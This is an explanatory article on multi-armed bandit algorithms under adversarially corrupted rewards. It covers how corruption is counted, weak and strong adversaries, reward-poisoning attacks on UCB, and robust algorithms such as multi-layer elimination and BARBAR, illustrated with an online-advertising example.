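# Bandit algorithms that withstand corrupted rewards, and how user identifiers and other side information protect them

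## What is a corrupted bandit problem, and how is corruption counted?

In each round of a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner picks one of several options and sees the reward for that option only. Its goal is to maximize its total reward over all rounds. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that pay out at different, unknown rates. In a corrupted bandit problem, an adversary also falsifies some of the rewards before the learner sees them.

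Online advertising is the usual example of a corrupted bandit problem. Each time someone opens a page, the platform picks one ad to display and earns money if the visitor clicks. It can learn the ads' click rates only by showing them. If it always shows the ad that has done best so far, it may never discover a better one, but trying every ad repeatedly wastes page views on ads that few people want. Bots also account for some of the clicks and non-clicks that the platform records.

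Leave the bots out for a moment. Each ad is an *arm*, and there are K arms and T rounds. In the stochastic version of the problem, the basic model in Aleksandrs Slivkins's textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), every arm has a fixed distribution of rewards between 0 and 1, and each draw of the arm yields a fresh, independent sample from it. The learner does not know the distribution or its mean, μ(a). Write μ* for the highest mean among the arms. The *gap* of an arm is Δ(a) = μ* − μ(a), the amount the learner loses on average by drawing that arm instead of the best one. *Regret* adds up these losses over the arms a₁, a₂, … that the learner actually draws:

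$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\mu^* - \mu(a_t)\right)$$

Because regret is calculated from the arms' mean rewards rather than from individual clicks, a learner that always draws the best arm has zero regret even if it happens to receive few clicks.

The running example is a platform that shows one of two ads, A or B, on each of T = 1,000,000 page views. Visitors click A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.5, so the gap is Δ = 0.1. These rates are unrealistically high, but they keep the arithmetic simple. Each click gives a reward of 1. Compared with always showing A, showing B every time would lose 100,000 clicks, and choosing by coin toss would lose about 50,000. A good algorithm loses roughly 1,000.

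### Confidence intervals and two standard algorithms

After n draws of an arm the learner has an average, and the average differs from the true mean by luck. Hoeffding's inequality limits the luck: for rewards between 0 and 1, the average of n independent samples misses the mean by more than r with probability at most 2e^(−2nr²). Setting

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n}}$$

makes that probability 2/T⁴, which is negligible. The range from the average minus r to the average plus r is the arm's *confidence interval*. With T at a million, 100 draws give an interval of ±0.53, which is useless. After 10,000 draws it is ±0.053, about half the gap between A and B.

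Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, turned this into an algorithm called UCB1, the best-known member of the upper confidence bound (UCB) family. It runs as follows:

1. Draw every arm once.
2. In each later round, compute an index for every arm: its average reward so far plus √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds played and n the number of times the learner has drawn that arm.
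3. Draw the arm with the highest index, update its average and its count, and go back to step 2.

Suppose that after 1,000 rounds the platform has shown A 800 times, with an average reward of 0.6, and B 200 times, with an average of 0.5. The index of A is 0.6 + 0.13 = 0.73 and that of B is 0.5 + 0.26 = 0.76, so the platform shows B next, despite its lower average. B's bonus is larger because the platform has less data on it. That bonus shrinks each time the platform shows B, so the platform will keep showing B often only if its rewards are high enough.

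That also limits the loss. As long as the confidence intervals hold, A's index is at least 0.6 and B's is at most 0.5 plus twice its bonus. UCB1 can therefore choose B only while B's bonus is at least 0.05, and the bonus falls below that after 8 ln T / Δ² draws of B, about 11,050 in the example. Auer and colleagues proved that the expected regret of UCB1 is at most the sum of 8 ln T / Δ(a) over the inferior arms, plus a small constant. For A and B, this bound is about 1,106 lost clicks out of a possible 100,000.

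*Active arm elimination* uses the same intervals to discard arms permanently. Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006) call it successive elimination in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*. They designed it to identify the best arm with high probability, but it also keeps regret low.

1. Mark every arm as active.
2. Draw each active arm once.
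3. Strike out any arm whose confidence interval lies wholly below the interval of another active arm.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until one arm is left, then draw that arm for the rest of the run.

In the example, the learner eliminates B once the two averages differ by more than twice the radius r. This typically happens after about 11,000 draws of each ad, so the learner again loses around 1,100 clicks. An unlucky run can take up to four times as long even when the confidence intervals hold. The learner never draws an eliminated arm again, so new rewards cannot correct that arm's average.

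Both algorithms rely on Hoeffding's inequality, so they assume that every reward is drawn from its arm's true distribution. Their confidence intervals account for random variation but not for corruption, which is why, according to *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization* (2026), UCB-type algorithms can break down once total corruption exceeds the order of log T.

### The protocol of 2018

Click fraud can corrupt the rewards that a bandit algorithm observes. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) describes a bot that repeatedly makes searches which trigger a certain ad and never clicks on it. This makes the ad's click rate look very low, which benefits its competitor. Fake reviews can similarly distort a restaurant's ratings. Corruption can also occur without malice, as when building work next door lowers a restaurant's ratings for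 a few months.

Bandit theory already had a model for hostile surroundings, in which an adversary may choose every reward. Algorithms for that model are hard to fool, but they give up the logarithmic regret that UCB1 achieves on honest data, and their guarantees typically grow with √T. Lykouris and colleagues wanted something in between, for data that are mostly honest. Each round of their protocol has four steps:

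1. The learner settles on a probability for each arm.
2. Every arm generates a true reward.
3. The adversary looks at these true rewards, at the learner's probabilities and at everything that happened in earlier rounds. It then fixes a reward between 0 and 1 for every arm, altered or not.
4. The learner draws one arm according to its probabilities and sees the adversary's version of that arm's reward.

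The learner never finds out whether a reward was genuine. It also does not know who sent the reward, though later work adds a user identifier that provides this information. In general, the learner does not know how much corruption to expect either, but Lykouris and colleagues found an algorithm that does not need this information.

Write r_S^t(a) for the true reward of arm a in round t and r^t(a) for the version that the adversary fixes. The *corruption budget* is

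$$C = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_{a} \left| r^t(a) - r_S^t(a) \right|$$

The corruption C is the largest change that the adversary makes to any arm in a round, added up over all rounds. Because the maximum is taken over all arms, a change counts even if the learner then draws a different arm, and changing several arms in the same round adds no more to C than the largest of those changes. Suppose A would have earned a click in some round and B would not. Erasing A's click adds 1 to C, and so does erasing it while also inventing a click for B. An adversary who does both in 50,000 such rounds, scattered at random through the run, brings both ads to an apparent click rate of 0.55, which makes them indistinguishable with C = 50,000.

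Lykouris and colleagues also count corruption separately for each arm. They define C(a) as the total change to the rewards of arm a, and show that the regret from an inferior arm depends only on its own C(a) and that of the best arm. Fraud against one mediocre ad among dozens therefore does not raise the regret bound for the others.

The adversary reacts to random rewards and to the learner's random draws, so the total corruption may differ from run to run. Lykouris and colleagues call a problem C-corrupted if the total is at most C in every possible run. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, instead treat C as a random quantity and state their bounds in terms of its actual value in the run.

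### Altered rounds, total size and rate

Corruption can be measured in at least three ways: the number of rounds in which the adversary alters something, the total size of the alterations, or the share of rounds affected. Papers use all three, sometimes under the same letter. Gupta and colleagues introduce C as the number of corrupted rounds and then generalise it to the total size given by the formula above. *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026), which studies bandits in which the learner sees some information about each visitor before choosing, lets the adversary corrupt at most C rounds, in any way it likes. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (2021) measures attacks by the expected number of contaminated rewards.

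With rewards between 0 and 1, no round can add more than 1 to the total size, so the total size never exceeds the number of altered rounds and can be far smaller. Suppose one adversary erases 60,000 of the roughly 600,000 clicks that ad A would earn if the platform showed it every time, while another keeps every click but lowers its recorded value from 1 to 0.9. Both attacks lower A's apparent mean from 0.6 to 0.54, and both have C of about 60,000, but the first alters 6% of the rounds and the second about 60%. A bound in terms of C is therefore the same for both attacks, but a defence that assumes most rounds are clean might withstand the first and offer no guarantee against the second.

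The *corruption rate* ρ is the fraction of rounds in which the adversary alters rewards, 0.06 and about 0.6 in these two attacks, so C is at most ρT. For a run of fixed length, the rate is equivalent to the count of altered rounds, but the two differ as the run gets longer. A fixed budget of C = 10,000 is 1% of a million rounds but only 0.1% of ten million, so it matters less as honest data accumulate. If bots instead account for a steady 1% of the traffic, the number of falsified rounds grows from 10,000 to 100,000. A steady share seems the more natural assumption for an ad platform, since fraudsters have no obvious reason to stop after a fixed number of clicks.

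### What the adversary knows when it acts

In the 2018 protocol, the adversary fixes its changes before the learner draws an arm, which makes it a *weak adversary*. A *strong adversary* sees which arm the learner drew and the reward it generated before deciding what the learner will observe.

Terminology differs between papers, which causes confusion. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, use "weak" and "strong" in the sense just given and place both Lykouris and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues under "weak". Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, use "strong" in the same sense, but they call the adversary of the 2018 protocol "medium" and keep "weak" for an oblivious adversary, which does not react to the learner. They also call it "corruption" when the adversary moves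 before the draw and an "attack" when it moves after.

A strong adversary can achieve the same effect with far less corruption because it acts after seeing the learner's choice. Suppose the adversary wants ad A to look as if nobody ever clicks on it. A weak adversary facing a learner that randomises cannot tell when A will appear, so it has to erase A's clicks in every round, about 600,000 of them. A strong adversary erases a click only when the platform has shown A. If the platform soon stops favouring A and shows it just 1,000 times in the whole run, the strong adversary erases only about 600 clicks. More generally, Wang and colleagues find that, depending on the algorithm, a strong adversary may need a budget of only order log T for an attack that requires order T from a weak one.

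The comparison depends on the learner randomising. UCB1 is deterministic, apart from ties, so anyone who knows the history can compute which arm it will draw next. Lykouris and colleagues point out that an adversary can then corrupt the best arm exactly when the learner is about to draw it. The weak adversary therefore has nearly all the advantages of the strong one against such an algorithm, which is a large part of why robust algorithms for the 2018 protocol randomise.

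Randomising also creates a weakness against a strong adversary. Many randomised algorithms divide each observed reward by the probability of drawing that arm, to correct for drawing some arms rarely. If an arm has probability 0.01, each reward from it is multiplied by 100. Against a weak adversary this does no harm on average, because the arm is drawn only one time in a hundred. Di and Gu explain that a strong adversary can leave rewards unchanged in most rounds and use its corruption budget only when a rarely drawn arm comes up. Changing the reward by 1 when the arm with probability 0.01 is drawn shifts the estimate by 100.

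Papers usually count corruption differently for strong and weak adversaries. For a strong adversary, the natural total is the sum over rounds of the change to the reward that the learner saw. For a weak one, it is the sum over rounds of the largest change to any arm's reward. Wang and colleagues write C for the first total and C′ for the second, while Di and Gu write C and C∞. The C of the 2018 formula is therefore the C′ or C∞ of these papers. The first total is never larger than the second, but a strong adversary can do more damage with the same budget, because only changes to rewards that the learner sees count against it.

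*Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu et al., 2024) shows that the timing of corruption and the way it is counted describe the same distinction between adversaries. A strong adversary could plan before the draw what it would do for each possible result, then carry out the part that applies. The only difference from an adversary that has to commit before the draw is then that just the executed part of the plan counts towards the strong adversary's budget.

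### Regret on true or on corrupted rewards

Regret compares the learner with the best arm, using either the true rewards or the corrupted rewards that the adversary put in their place. The choice depends on whether corrupted rewards have real value, for example whether an ad platform earns anything when a bot clicks on an ad. Lykouris and colleagues use corrupted rewards in their main definition, but note that corruptions should not count in applications such as spam. Gupta and colleagues measure regret by the true means and argue that, for click fraud and fake reviews, the goal is performance on genuine rewards. Wang and colleagues also use true rewards, as do Di and Gu. True rewards seem right for the ad platform, which wants ads that real customers like.

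The choice between the two versions of regret matters little when corruption is modest. If the largest change to any arm's reward in a round is c, the adversary has moved the learner's reward and the comparison arm's reward by at most c each, so the difference between them has moved by at most 2c. Summed over all rounds, the two versions of regret differ by at most 2C. (Lykouris and colleagues give at most C, but the factor of two does not change the order of growth.) A bound that already contains a term of order C therefore carries over from one measure to the other.

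The two measures of regret can diverge when corruption is heavy. Lykouris and colleagues give a case with two arms whose gap is 1, where the adversary makes the arms look identical for the first C rounds. The learner can only guess, so it loses about C/2 on true rewards. It loses nothing on corrupted rewards in those rounds, because both arms appear to give the same reward. This difference explains how Exp3, an algorithm built for fully adversarial rewards, can guarantee regret of order √T on corrupted rewards whatever the value of C, even though no algorithm can guarantee less than order C on true rewards. In the running example, the two measures can differ by at most 2,000 clicks when C = 1,000 and by at most 100,000 when C = 50,000. The platform would lose 100,000 clicks by showing the wrong ad a million times.

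## How little corruption misleads a standard algorithm?

Active arm elimination makes its one irreversible decision early in the run, so an adversary only needs to corrupt rewards until then. Suppose bots erase every click on ad A from the first page view. A's average is then 0 while B's stays near 0.5, so B appears better by 0.5. The algorithm eliminates an arm after 8 ln T / g² draws of each arm, where g is the apparent gap between their averages. Elimination therefore comes after about 442 draws of each ad, instead of the 11,000 or so of an honest run. By page view 884, the learner has eliminated A and the bots have erased only about 265 clicks.

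The bots can stop at this point. The learner shows B on the remaining 999,000 page views and loses nearly 100,000 clicks. It never recovers, because all the honest data that arrive later are about B. Lykouris and colleagues state more generally that corrupting the first O(log T) rounds (at most some constant times log T) can make the algorithm eliminate the best arm. Because of the logarithm, the corruption needed grows much more slowly than the length of the run. Over a billion page views, the bots would have to erase about 400 clicks, 50% more than over a million, and the learner would lose a thousand times as many clicks.

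A weak adversary can do all this because the learner draws the active arms in a fixed rotation, so anyone can work out when A's turn comes. Bots that also click on B every time need even less corruption, getting A eliminated after 111 draws of each ad with about 120 false records in total.

UCB1 never discards an arm. The bonus of a neglected arm grows with ln t, so UCB1 eventually draws the arm again, but ln t grows so slowly that this can take a very long time. If the first 80 rewards from A are all zero, UCB1 next shows A at around page view 50,000. After 90 zeros it next shows A at around 140,000, after 100 at around 400,000, and after 110 not within the million page views. About 66 of those 110 showings would have brought a click, so by erasing about 66 clicks the bots make the platform lose nearly 100,000.

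### An attack on every efficient algorithm

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first attacks of this kind for a strong adversary. The adversary picks an inferior arm as its target and leaves that arm's rewards alone. Whenever the learner draws a different arm, the adversary lowers the reward just enough to keep that arm's average a safe margin below the target's. Raising the target's rewards instead would mean changing rewards in almost every round, because a successful attack makes the learner draw the target almost every time. In a simulation against UCB with two arms, the learner drew the inferior arm in all but two of ten million rounds. Without the attack, it drew that arm 156 times.

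That attack came in separate versions for different algorithms. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) presents an attack that works without knowing which algorithm the learner runs. The adversary estimates how far each arm's mean lies above the target's, adds a margin for error and subtracts the result from every reward of that arm. This works on any algorithm with O(log T) regret and requires O(log T) total corruption, although in simulations against UCB it required much more corruption than Jun and colleagues' UCB-specific attack.

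Both attacks may record rewards of any size, including impossible ones such as a negative number of clicks. In *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues describe an even simpler attack that keeps rewards between 0 and 1. The adversary records a zero whenever the learner draws any arm other than the target, so it does not need to know or estimate the arms' means.

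The proof uses the learner's own guarantee against it. Take B as the target, and write μ(B) for its mean. The learner cannot tell the falsified problem from an honest one in which B has mean μ(B) and every other arm has mean 0. In that problem B is the best arm, with a gap of μ(B) over all the others. An algorithm with O(log T) regret on every honest problem must therefore have low regret on this one, which means that it seldom draws the other arms. If N is the number of times it does so, its apparent regret is μ(B) times N, and for a standard guarantee with some constant c,

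$$\mu(B)\,\mathbb{E}[N] \le \frac{c\,(K-1)\log T}{\mu(B)}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathbb{E}[N] \le \frac{c\,(K-1)\log T}{\mu(B)^2}$$

The adversary alters a reward only on those N draws, so the expected number of alterations is O(log T). In all the other rounds the learner draws B, and its true regret grows linearly in T. An algorithm that quickly learns to avoid bad arms also quickly learns to avoid arms that the adversary has made look bad, so the adversary needs to falsify only a few rewards.

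In the running example K is 2, ln T is 13.8 and μ(B) is 0.5, so (K−1) ln T / μ(B)² is about 55. This is multiplied by a constant that depends on the algorithm. For UCB1 the constant is 8 in the bound of Auer and colleagues, so the algorithm draws A at most about 442 times. The true figure is closer to the 110 calculated above, because the bound allows for random variation and a run of identical zeros has none. Either way, the adversary falsifies at most a few hundred of the million rewards, and the platform loses about 100,000 clicks.

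The corruption needed rises steeply as the target gets worse. Lowering the target's click rate from 0.5 to 0.05 makes the bound a hundred times larger, and if nobody clicks on the target, setting the other arms' rewards to zero only produces a tie. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) addresses this last case for learners that start with past data. An attacker who poisons that data beforehand can succeed even when the target's mean is at the bottom of the reward range.

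### Why UCB cannot be misled for less

Order log T is also the least corruption that can mislead UCB. Rangi and colleagues prove this for a version of UCB whose bonus is √(8 ln t / n), twice that of UCB1. Their key result is that, for large enough t, this algorithm has drawn every arm at least ln(t/2) times by round t, whatever rewards it receives. With two arms, a t of about 13,000 is large enough.

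To see why, suppose that by round t the learner has drawn A fewer than ln(t/2) times. Then A's bonus has been above √8, or about 2.8, throughout the second half of those rounds. Another arm's average cannot exceed 1, and its bonus drops below 1 once the learner has drawn it more than 8 ln t times, so its index is then below 2 and the learner will not choose it over A. The learner can therefore draw each other arm only about 8 ln t times in the second half, which is 111 times when t is a million. Almost all of the 500,000 draws in that half must then go to A, which contradicts the assumption that the learner drew A fewer than ln(t/2) times.

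This minimum limits the effect of a small corruption budget. Suppose the adversary's total corruption is of smaller order than log T. Late in a long run, the learner has drawn every arm more than that many times, so the corruption can shift an arm's average by only a little over a third of its bonus. The confidence intervals therefore still work, and regret grows more slowly than T. The same holds if only the expected corruption is that small. Therefore, no attack with corruption of smaller order than log T can force linear regret on every algorithm with O(log T) regret.

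The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because regret can grow more slowly than T and still be far above log T. In a run of a million rounds, log T is only about 14, and UCB's minimum of ln(t/2) draws comes to 13 showings of each ad. A budget "of smaller order" than those 13 showings amounts to a handful of clicks.

The lower bound also requires rewards to stay between 0 and 1. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, allowed alterations of unlimited size and found that a total of about √log T is enough to mislead UCB. An adversary who falsifies c draws of an arm has to lower its average by about √(log T / c) to cancel the bonus. The total alteration therefore grows with √(c log T) and is smallest when the adversary falsifies only one or two draws. In the running example, recording a reward of −5 the first time A is shown would be enough. Even at the end of the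 run, A's index would be −5 + 5.26 = 0.26, well below B's. Any sensible ad platform would reject a record of minus five clicks, so the log T figure applies there.

### Attackers who can only add fake records

In all these attacks the adversary rewrites genuine rewards, which a fraudster outside the platform can rarely do. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can only add records, such as a competitor who posts fake reviews. Each fake record consists of an arm and a reward within the permitted range, and the learner treats it as another draw of that arm.

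Suppose the platform has shown A 500 times and recorded 300 clicks, and bots then add 500 fake views of A without a click. A's average falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Its bonus also falls, because UCB1 counts the fake views as real. Even at the end of the run, A's index would be only 0.30 + 0.17 = 0.47, so UCB1 does not show A again.

Zeng and colleagues prove the general result for UCB. Once an arm has on the order of log T records and its average reward is a set margin below the target arm's, UCB very probably does not choose it again before the run ends. The attacker therefore needs O(log T) fake records for each arm it wants to suppress, as long as the lowest permitted reward is far enough below the target's mean. A second version of the attack adds the fake records in small batches with pauses between them, since a sudden burst of bad reviews might trigger fraud detection.

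They tested both versions on ten films, with reward rates taken from real viewers' ratings and the least popular film as the target. In a run of a million records, with batches of at most ten, UCB selected the target 99.68% of the time under either version. When the attacker added the same number of fake records at random times, UCB selected the target 0.02% of the time. The attack therefore depends heavily on timing, which it chooses using the number of draws and the average reward of each arm. A competitor posting reviews from outside may not have those figures.

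The attack also assumes that the learner accepts every record. If customers keep reviewing a restaurant after the platform stops recommending it, their honest reviews dilute the fakes, and the attacker may need a number of fakes proportional to T. The model also has no user accounts, so the learner cannot notice that a few accounts sent all the bad reviews.

### What randomising does for the learner

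If the learner randomises, a weak adversary can no longer time its corruption exactly. Suppose that the elimination algorithm tosses a coin in each round to decide which of the active ads to show. A weak adversary then has to erase A's clicks in every early round, including those in which the coin picks B. This doubles the corruption it needs, from 265 clicks to about 530. Randomising therefore helps somewhat, but the corruption needed is still of order log T.

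Randomising helps much more if the learner keeps drawing a suspect arm rarely and unpredictably. If it shows A on a random 1% of page views, a weak adversary has to corrupt A's reward in about 100 rounds for the learner to see one corrupted reward. Lykouris and colleagues use this by running two copies of active arm elimination, each with its own averages. The slow copy chooses the arm in a random fraction 1/C of the rounds and learns only from those. On average, it receives only about 1 unit of a weak adversary's budget of C, however the adversary spreads it, so its data are almost clean. According to Rangi and colleagues, a weak adversary needs a budget of order T to force linear regret on the randomised algorithm of Gupta and colleagues.

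A strong adversary still needs to corrupt only the page views on which A appears. Once the fast copy has dropped A, the adversary can also tell that the slow copy is learning from those page views, because only the slow copy still draws A.

The zeroing argument doesn't require the learner to be predictable, and simulations support this. Jun and colleagues also attacked ε-greedy, which picks a random arm with a small probability (1/t in round t of their test) and otherwise picks the arm with the best average reward. Over 10,000 rounds, it chose the inferior target arm 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without. Liu and Shroff attribute the apparent conflict between their pessimistic result and the robust algorithm of 2018 to the difference between strong and weak adversaries.

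A learner can force a strong adversary to do more corruption by exploring more, because the adversary must falsify another reward each time the learner draws a suppressed arm. However, the extra exploration increases regret when nobody corrupts the rewards. Wang and colleagues, adapting earlier results, state that for any algorithm, a strong adversary can force linear regret with a corruption budget of the same order as the algorithm's regret when nobody attacks it. UCB1 explores little, so it performs well on honest clicks but takes little corruption to mislead. An algorithm that takes more corruption to mislead must also lose more clicks when there are no bots.

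## How do robust algorithms cope with corruption of unknown size?

A learner that knows a limit C on the total corruption can repair active arm elimination with a single change. False rewards totalling at most C can move the average of n(a) draws of arm a by at most C/n(a), so the learner widens that arm's confidence interval by the same amount. The radius becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln T}{n(a)}} + \frac{C}{n(a)}$$

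Lykouris and colleagues start from this. As long as random noise stays within its usual bounds, every interval now contains its arm's true mean, whatever the adversary does. An inferior arm's interval therefore can't lie entirely above the best arm's, so the learner never eliminates the best arm.

Inferior arms survive longer than before, and the delay determines the regret. Write r for the first part of the radius when every active arm has had n draws. The learner eliminates an inferior arm once its recorded average falls short of the best arm's by more than 2r + 2C/n. The true shortfall is Δ, and luck and corruption together can hide at most 2r + 2C/n of it. Elimination therefore comes, at the latest, when Δ exceeds 4r + 4C/n. This is sure to have happened once r and C/n are both below Δ/8, which takes at most

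$$n = \frac{128\ln T}{\Delta^2} + \frac{8C}{\Delta}$$

draws. Each draw costs Δ, so the arm contributes at most 128 ln T/Δ + 8C to the regret. The gap has cancelled out of the corruption term. Over all inferior arms, the regret is of order KC plus the sum of log T/Δ(a). (Lykouris and colleagues state their theorem with C/Δ(a) for each arm and remark later that C alone is enough.) Gupta and colleagues sketch a variant for known C that also drops the factor K, by drawing arms at random in blocks so long that C is a small part of each.

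The argument depends only on changes to rewards that the learner saw, and it holds even if the adversary acts after the draw. Widened intervals therefore also work against a strong adversary.

Suppose the platform allows for C = 1,000. If all clicks are honest, it eliminates B after about 41,000 showings of each ad instead of 11,000, and loses about 4,100 clicks instead of 1,100. If bots do erase 1,000 of A's clicks, the loss rises to about 5,500. Most of the added loss therefore occurs even when nobody cheats. Setting the allowance too low is far worse. Bots that falsify about 2,800 records, by erasing A's clicks and inventing clicks for B, get A eliminated after about 2,500 showings of each ad, and the platform loses nearly 100,000 clicks. A platform seldom knows how many bots it has, so it would prefer an algorithm whose loss depends on the corruption that actually occurs.

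### A fast copy and a slow copy

Lykouris and colleagues first remove the performance loss on uncorrupted data, still assuming that C is known. They use the fast and slow copies of active arm elimination from the last section. The slow copy receives about one unit of corruption on average and, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than ln(1/δ) + 3, which is about 17 when δ is one in a million. It can therefore widen its intervals by about 17/n instead of C/n.

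Each round runs as follows:

1. Pick the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise.
2. Among the arms still active in that copy, draw the one it has drawn least often, and update that copy's averages only.
3. If the copy's confidence intervals now separate two arms, eliminate the lower one from that copy. If this is the slow copy, eliminate the arm from the fast copy as well.
4. If the fast copy has no arms left when its turn comes, draw any arm still active in the slow copy.

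Eliminations pass only from the slow copy to the fast one, because the slow copy's data are nearly clean. Suppose bots have caused the fast copy to eliminate A. The fast copy then shows B until the slow copy has enough data to eliminate B. That leaves the fast copy with no arms, so step 4 sends it back to A.

On honest data, each copy eliminates the inferior arms after roughly the usual number of draws, so the regret is about double that of the standard algorithm and does not depend on C. Under attack, the fast copy may draw an inferior arm in almost every round until the slow copy steps in. The slow copy needs on the order of log T/Δ² draws of that arm. It takes turns among up to K arms and moves only once in C rounds, so this takes about KC log T/Δ² rounds. At a cost of Δ per round, the regret is of order

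$$\frac{K\,C\log T}{\Delta}$$

and the guarantee that holds with high probability has one more logarithm. With widened intervals the gap cancelled, because the learner only had to dilute the corruption. Here C multiplies the whole time it takes to tell the arms apart, and that time grows as 1/Δ².

The difference is large in practice. The slow copy needs about 11,700 draws of each ad, or 23,400 moves in total, to separate A from B. With C = 1,000, those moves take about 23 million page views, far more than the run contains.

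### A layer for every level of corruption

When the total corruption C is unknown, Lykouris and colleagues run about log₂ T copies of a bandit algorithm at once, called layers, where T is the number of rounds. In each round, the learner picks layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), and the small remaining probability goes to layer 1. A run of a million page views has about 20 layers, with layer 1 making about half the choices and layer 10 about one in a thousand. On average, layer ℓ receives C/2^ℓ of the corruption, so every layer from about log₂ C upwards receives one unit or less. The learner doesn't need to know which layers these are.

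When a layer eliminates an arm, the algorithm also removes it from all faster layers. If the chosen layer has no arms left, the learner plays an arm from the fastest layer that still has one. Lykouris and colleagues call this a race because the fast layers narrow to one arm early and the slower ones later keep or eliminate it.

Suppose bots erase every click that A would earn in the first 2,300 page views, about 1,400 clicks. Layer 1 then eliminates A and begins to show B on half of all page views. Layer 2 has shown A only about 290 times, too few to eliminate it even though its average there is zero. Once the bots stop, layer 2 receives honest clicks, and after about 120,000 page views it has enough to eliminate B. The algorithm then removes B from layer 1 as well, which leaves layer 1 with no options of its own, so it shows A, the option layer 2 kept. By then layer 1 has lost about 6,000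 clicks, compared with nearly 100,000 if it had run alone.

The general bound is much more pessimistic. It has to allow for an adversary who times the corruption to hold up each layer in turn, so the proof relies only on the first layer that sees about one unit of corruption or less. With C = 1,400 this is layer 11, which makes fewer than 500 moves in a million page views. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is of order

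$$\sum_{a \neq a^*} \frac{K\,C\log(KT/\delta) + \log T}{\Delta(a)}\,\log(KT/\delta)$$

where a* is the best arm. The guarantee applies only to a weak adversary, and it has the same order on corrupted and on true rewards.

Even on honest data, the race performs worse than standard elimination because slower layers don't use the results of faster ones. In the running example, layers 1 to 5 must each show B 11,700 times, and the slower layers keep showing both ads until the run ends. The platform loses roughly 7,000 clicks, compared with 1,100 under standard elimination.

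### BARBAR

Gupta and colleagues designed BARBAR (Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse), whose regret bound adds the corruption to the usual regret instead of multiplying the two. The algorithm works in *epochs*, blocks of rounds that grow longer, and never eliminates an arm. The worse an arm looked in one epoch, the less often BARBAR draws it in the next.

The learner keeps an estimated gap for every arm, which starts at 1. A constant λ, equal to 1024 ln(8K log₂ T/δ), sets the number of draws needed for a reliable estimate. Write D(a) for the estimated gap of arm a at the start of epoch m. The epoch then has five steps:

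1. Plan n(a) = λ/D(a)² draws of each arm. The length N of the epoch is the sum of these numbers.
2. In each of the N rounds, draw an arm at random, choosing arm a with probability n(a)/N.
3. At the end of the epoch, divide each arm's total reward in this epoch by n(a) to get its average.
4. Subtract D(a)/16 from each average, as an allowance for error, and take the highest result as a cautious estimate of the best mean.
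5. Set the new estimated gap of each arm to this best mean minus the arm's own average, but never less than 2^(−m).

Without corruption, the early epochs are too crude to tell ads A and B apart. Both estimated gaps stay at the minimum, which halves each time, so the algorithm shows the ads equally often in epochs of 2λ, 8λ, 32λ and 128λ page views. After the fourth epoch the minimum is 1/16, which is below the true gap of 0.1, and the algorithm begins to treat the ads differently. By epoch 7 it plans to show A 4,096λ times and B about 104λ times. Each later epoch is almost four times as long as the one before, but B still gets about 100λ showings, or λ/Δ². The algorithm therefore loses about λ/Δ clicks per epoch. There are at most log₂ T epochs and λ contains another logarithm, so the total loss is roughly (log² T)/Δ.

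Randomising the draws limits the effect of corruption within an epoch, as it does for the slow copy. On average, only a fraction n(B)/N of a weak adversary's corruption reaches B. Spread over n(B) draws, this shifts B's average by about C/N, whereas predictable draws would allow a shift of C/n(B). The average of a rarely drawn arm is therefore no easier to distort than that of a frequently drawn one. Gupta and colleagues allow for twice that shift, plus D(a)/16 for random variation, and show that all the estimates stay within these limits with probability at least 1 − δ.

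Corruption in one epoch can affect the next because it changes how often the learner draws each arm. Suppose the bots make A look worse than B by half a click. The next epoch then has only 4λ showings of A. This is still enough to estimate A's click rate to within about 0.03, because the learner always plans enough draws for a precision of one sixteenth of the estimated gap. The new estimate also uses only new data, so a large error in one epoch can leave only a small error in the next. The proof shows that the inherited error shrinks at least eightfold each epoch.

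The maximum number of draws of a bad arm grows fourfold per epoch, because it is inversely proportional to the square of the smallest permitted gap, which halves. Old corruption has one eighth of its former influence over four times as many draws, so the damage it can do halves with every epoch. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on adds up to at most 2, corruption totalling C_s in epoch s adds at most a constant times C_s to the regret from each inferior arm over the rest of the run. Summing over epochs and over up to K − 1 arms gives the KC term.

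A more careful version of the same argument separates the epochs where the corruption carried forward is small compared with an arm's gap Δ from those where it is large. If it is small, the estimated gap is at least Δ/32 once the epochs are fine enough to detect the arm, so the arm adds regret of at most order λ/Δ in that epoch. If it is large, the learner may draw the arm as often as the epoch permits, but the gap is at most 32 times the carried-over corruption, so each mistaken draw adds little regret when the corruption is small.

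With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret on true rewards is of order

$$K\,C + \sum_{a\neq a^*}\frac{\log T}{\Delta(a)}\,\log\!\left(\frac{K\log T}{\delta}\right)$$

BARBAR's advantage over the race is greatest when the arms are hard to tell apart. Gupta and colleagues consider gaps of √(K/T), for which any algorithm loses about √(KT) even without corruption. With these gaps, BARBAR tolerates corruption of up to about √(T/K), or about 700 false rewards for two ads and a million page views, with practically no further loss. The bound for the race is already worse once C exceeds a constant.

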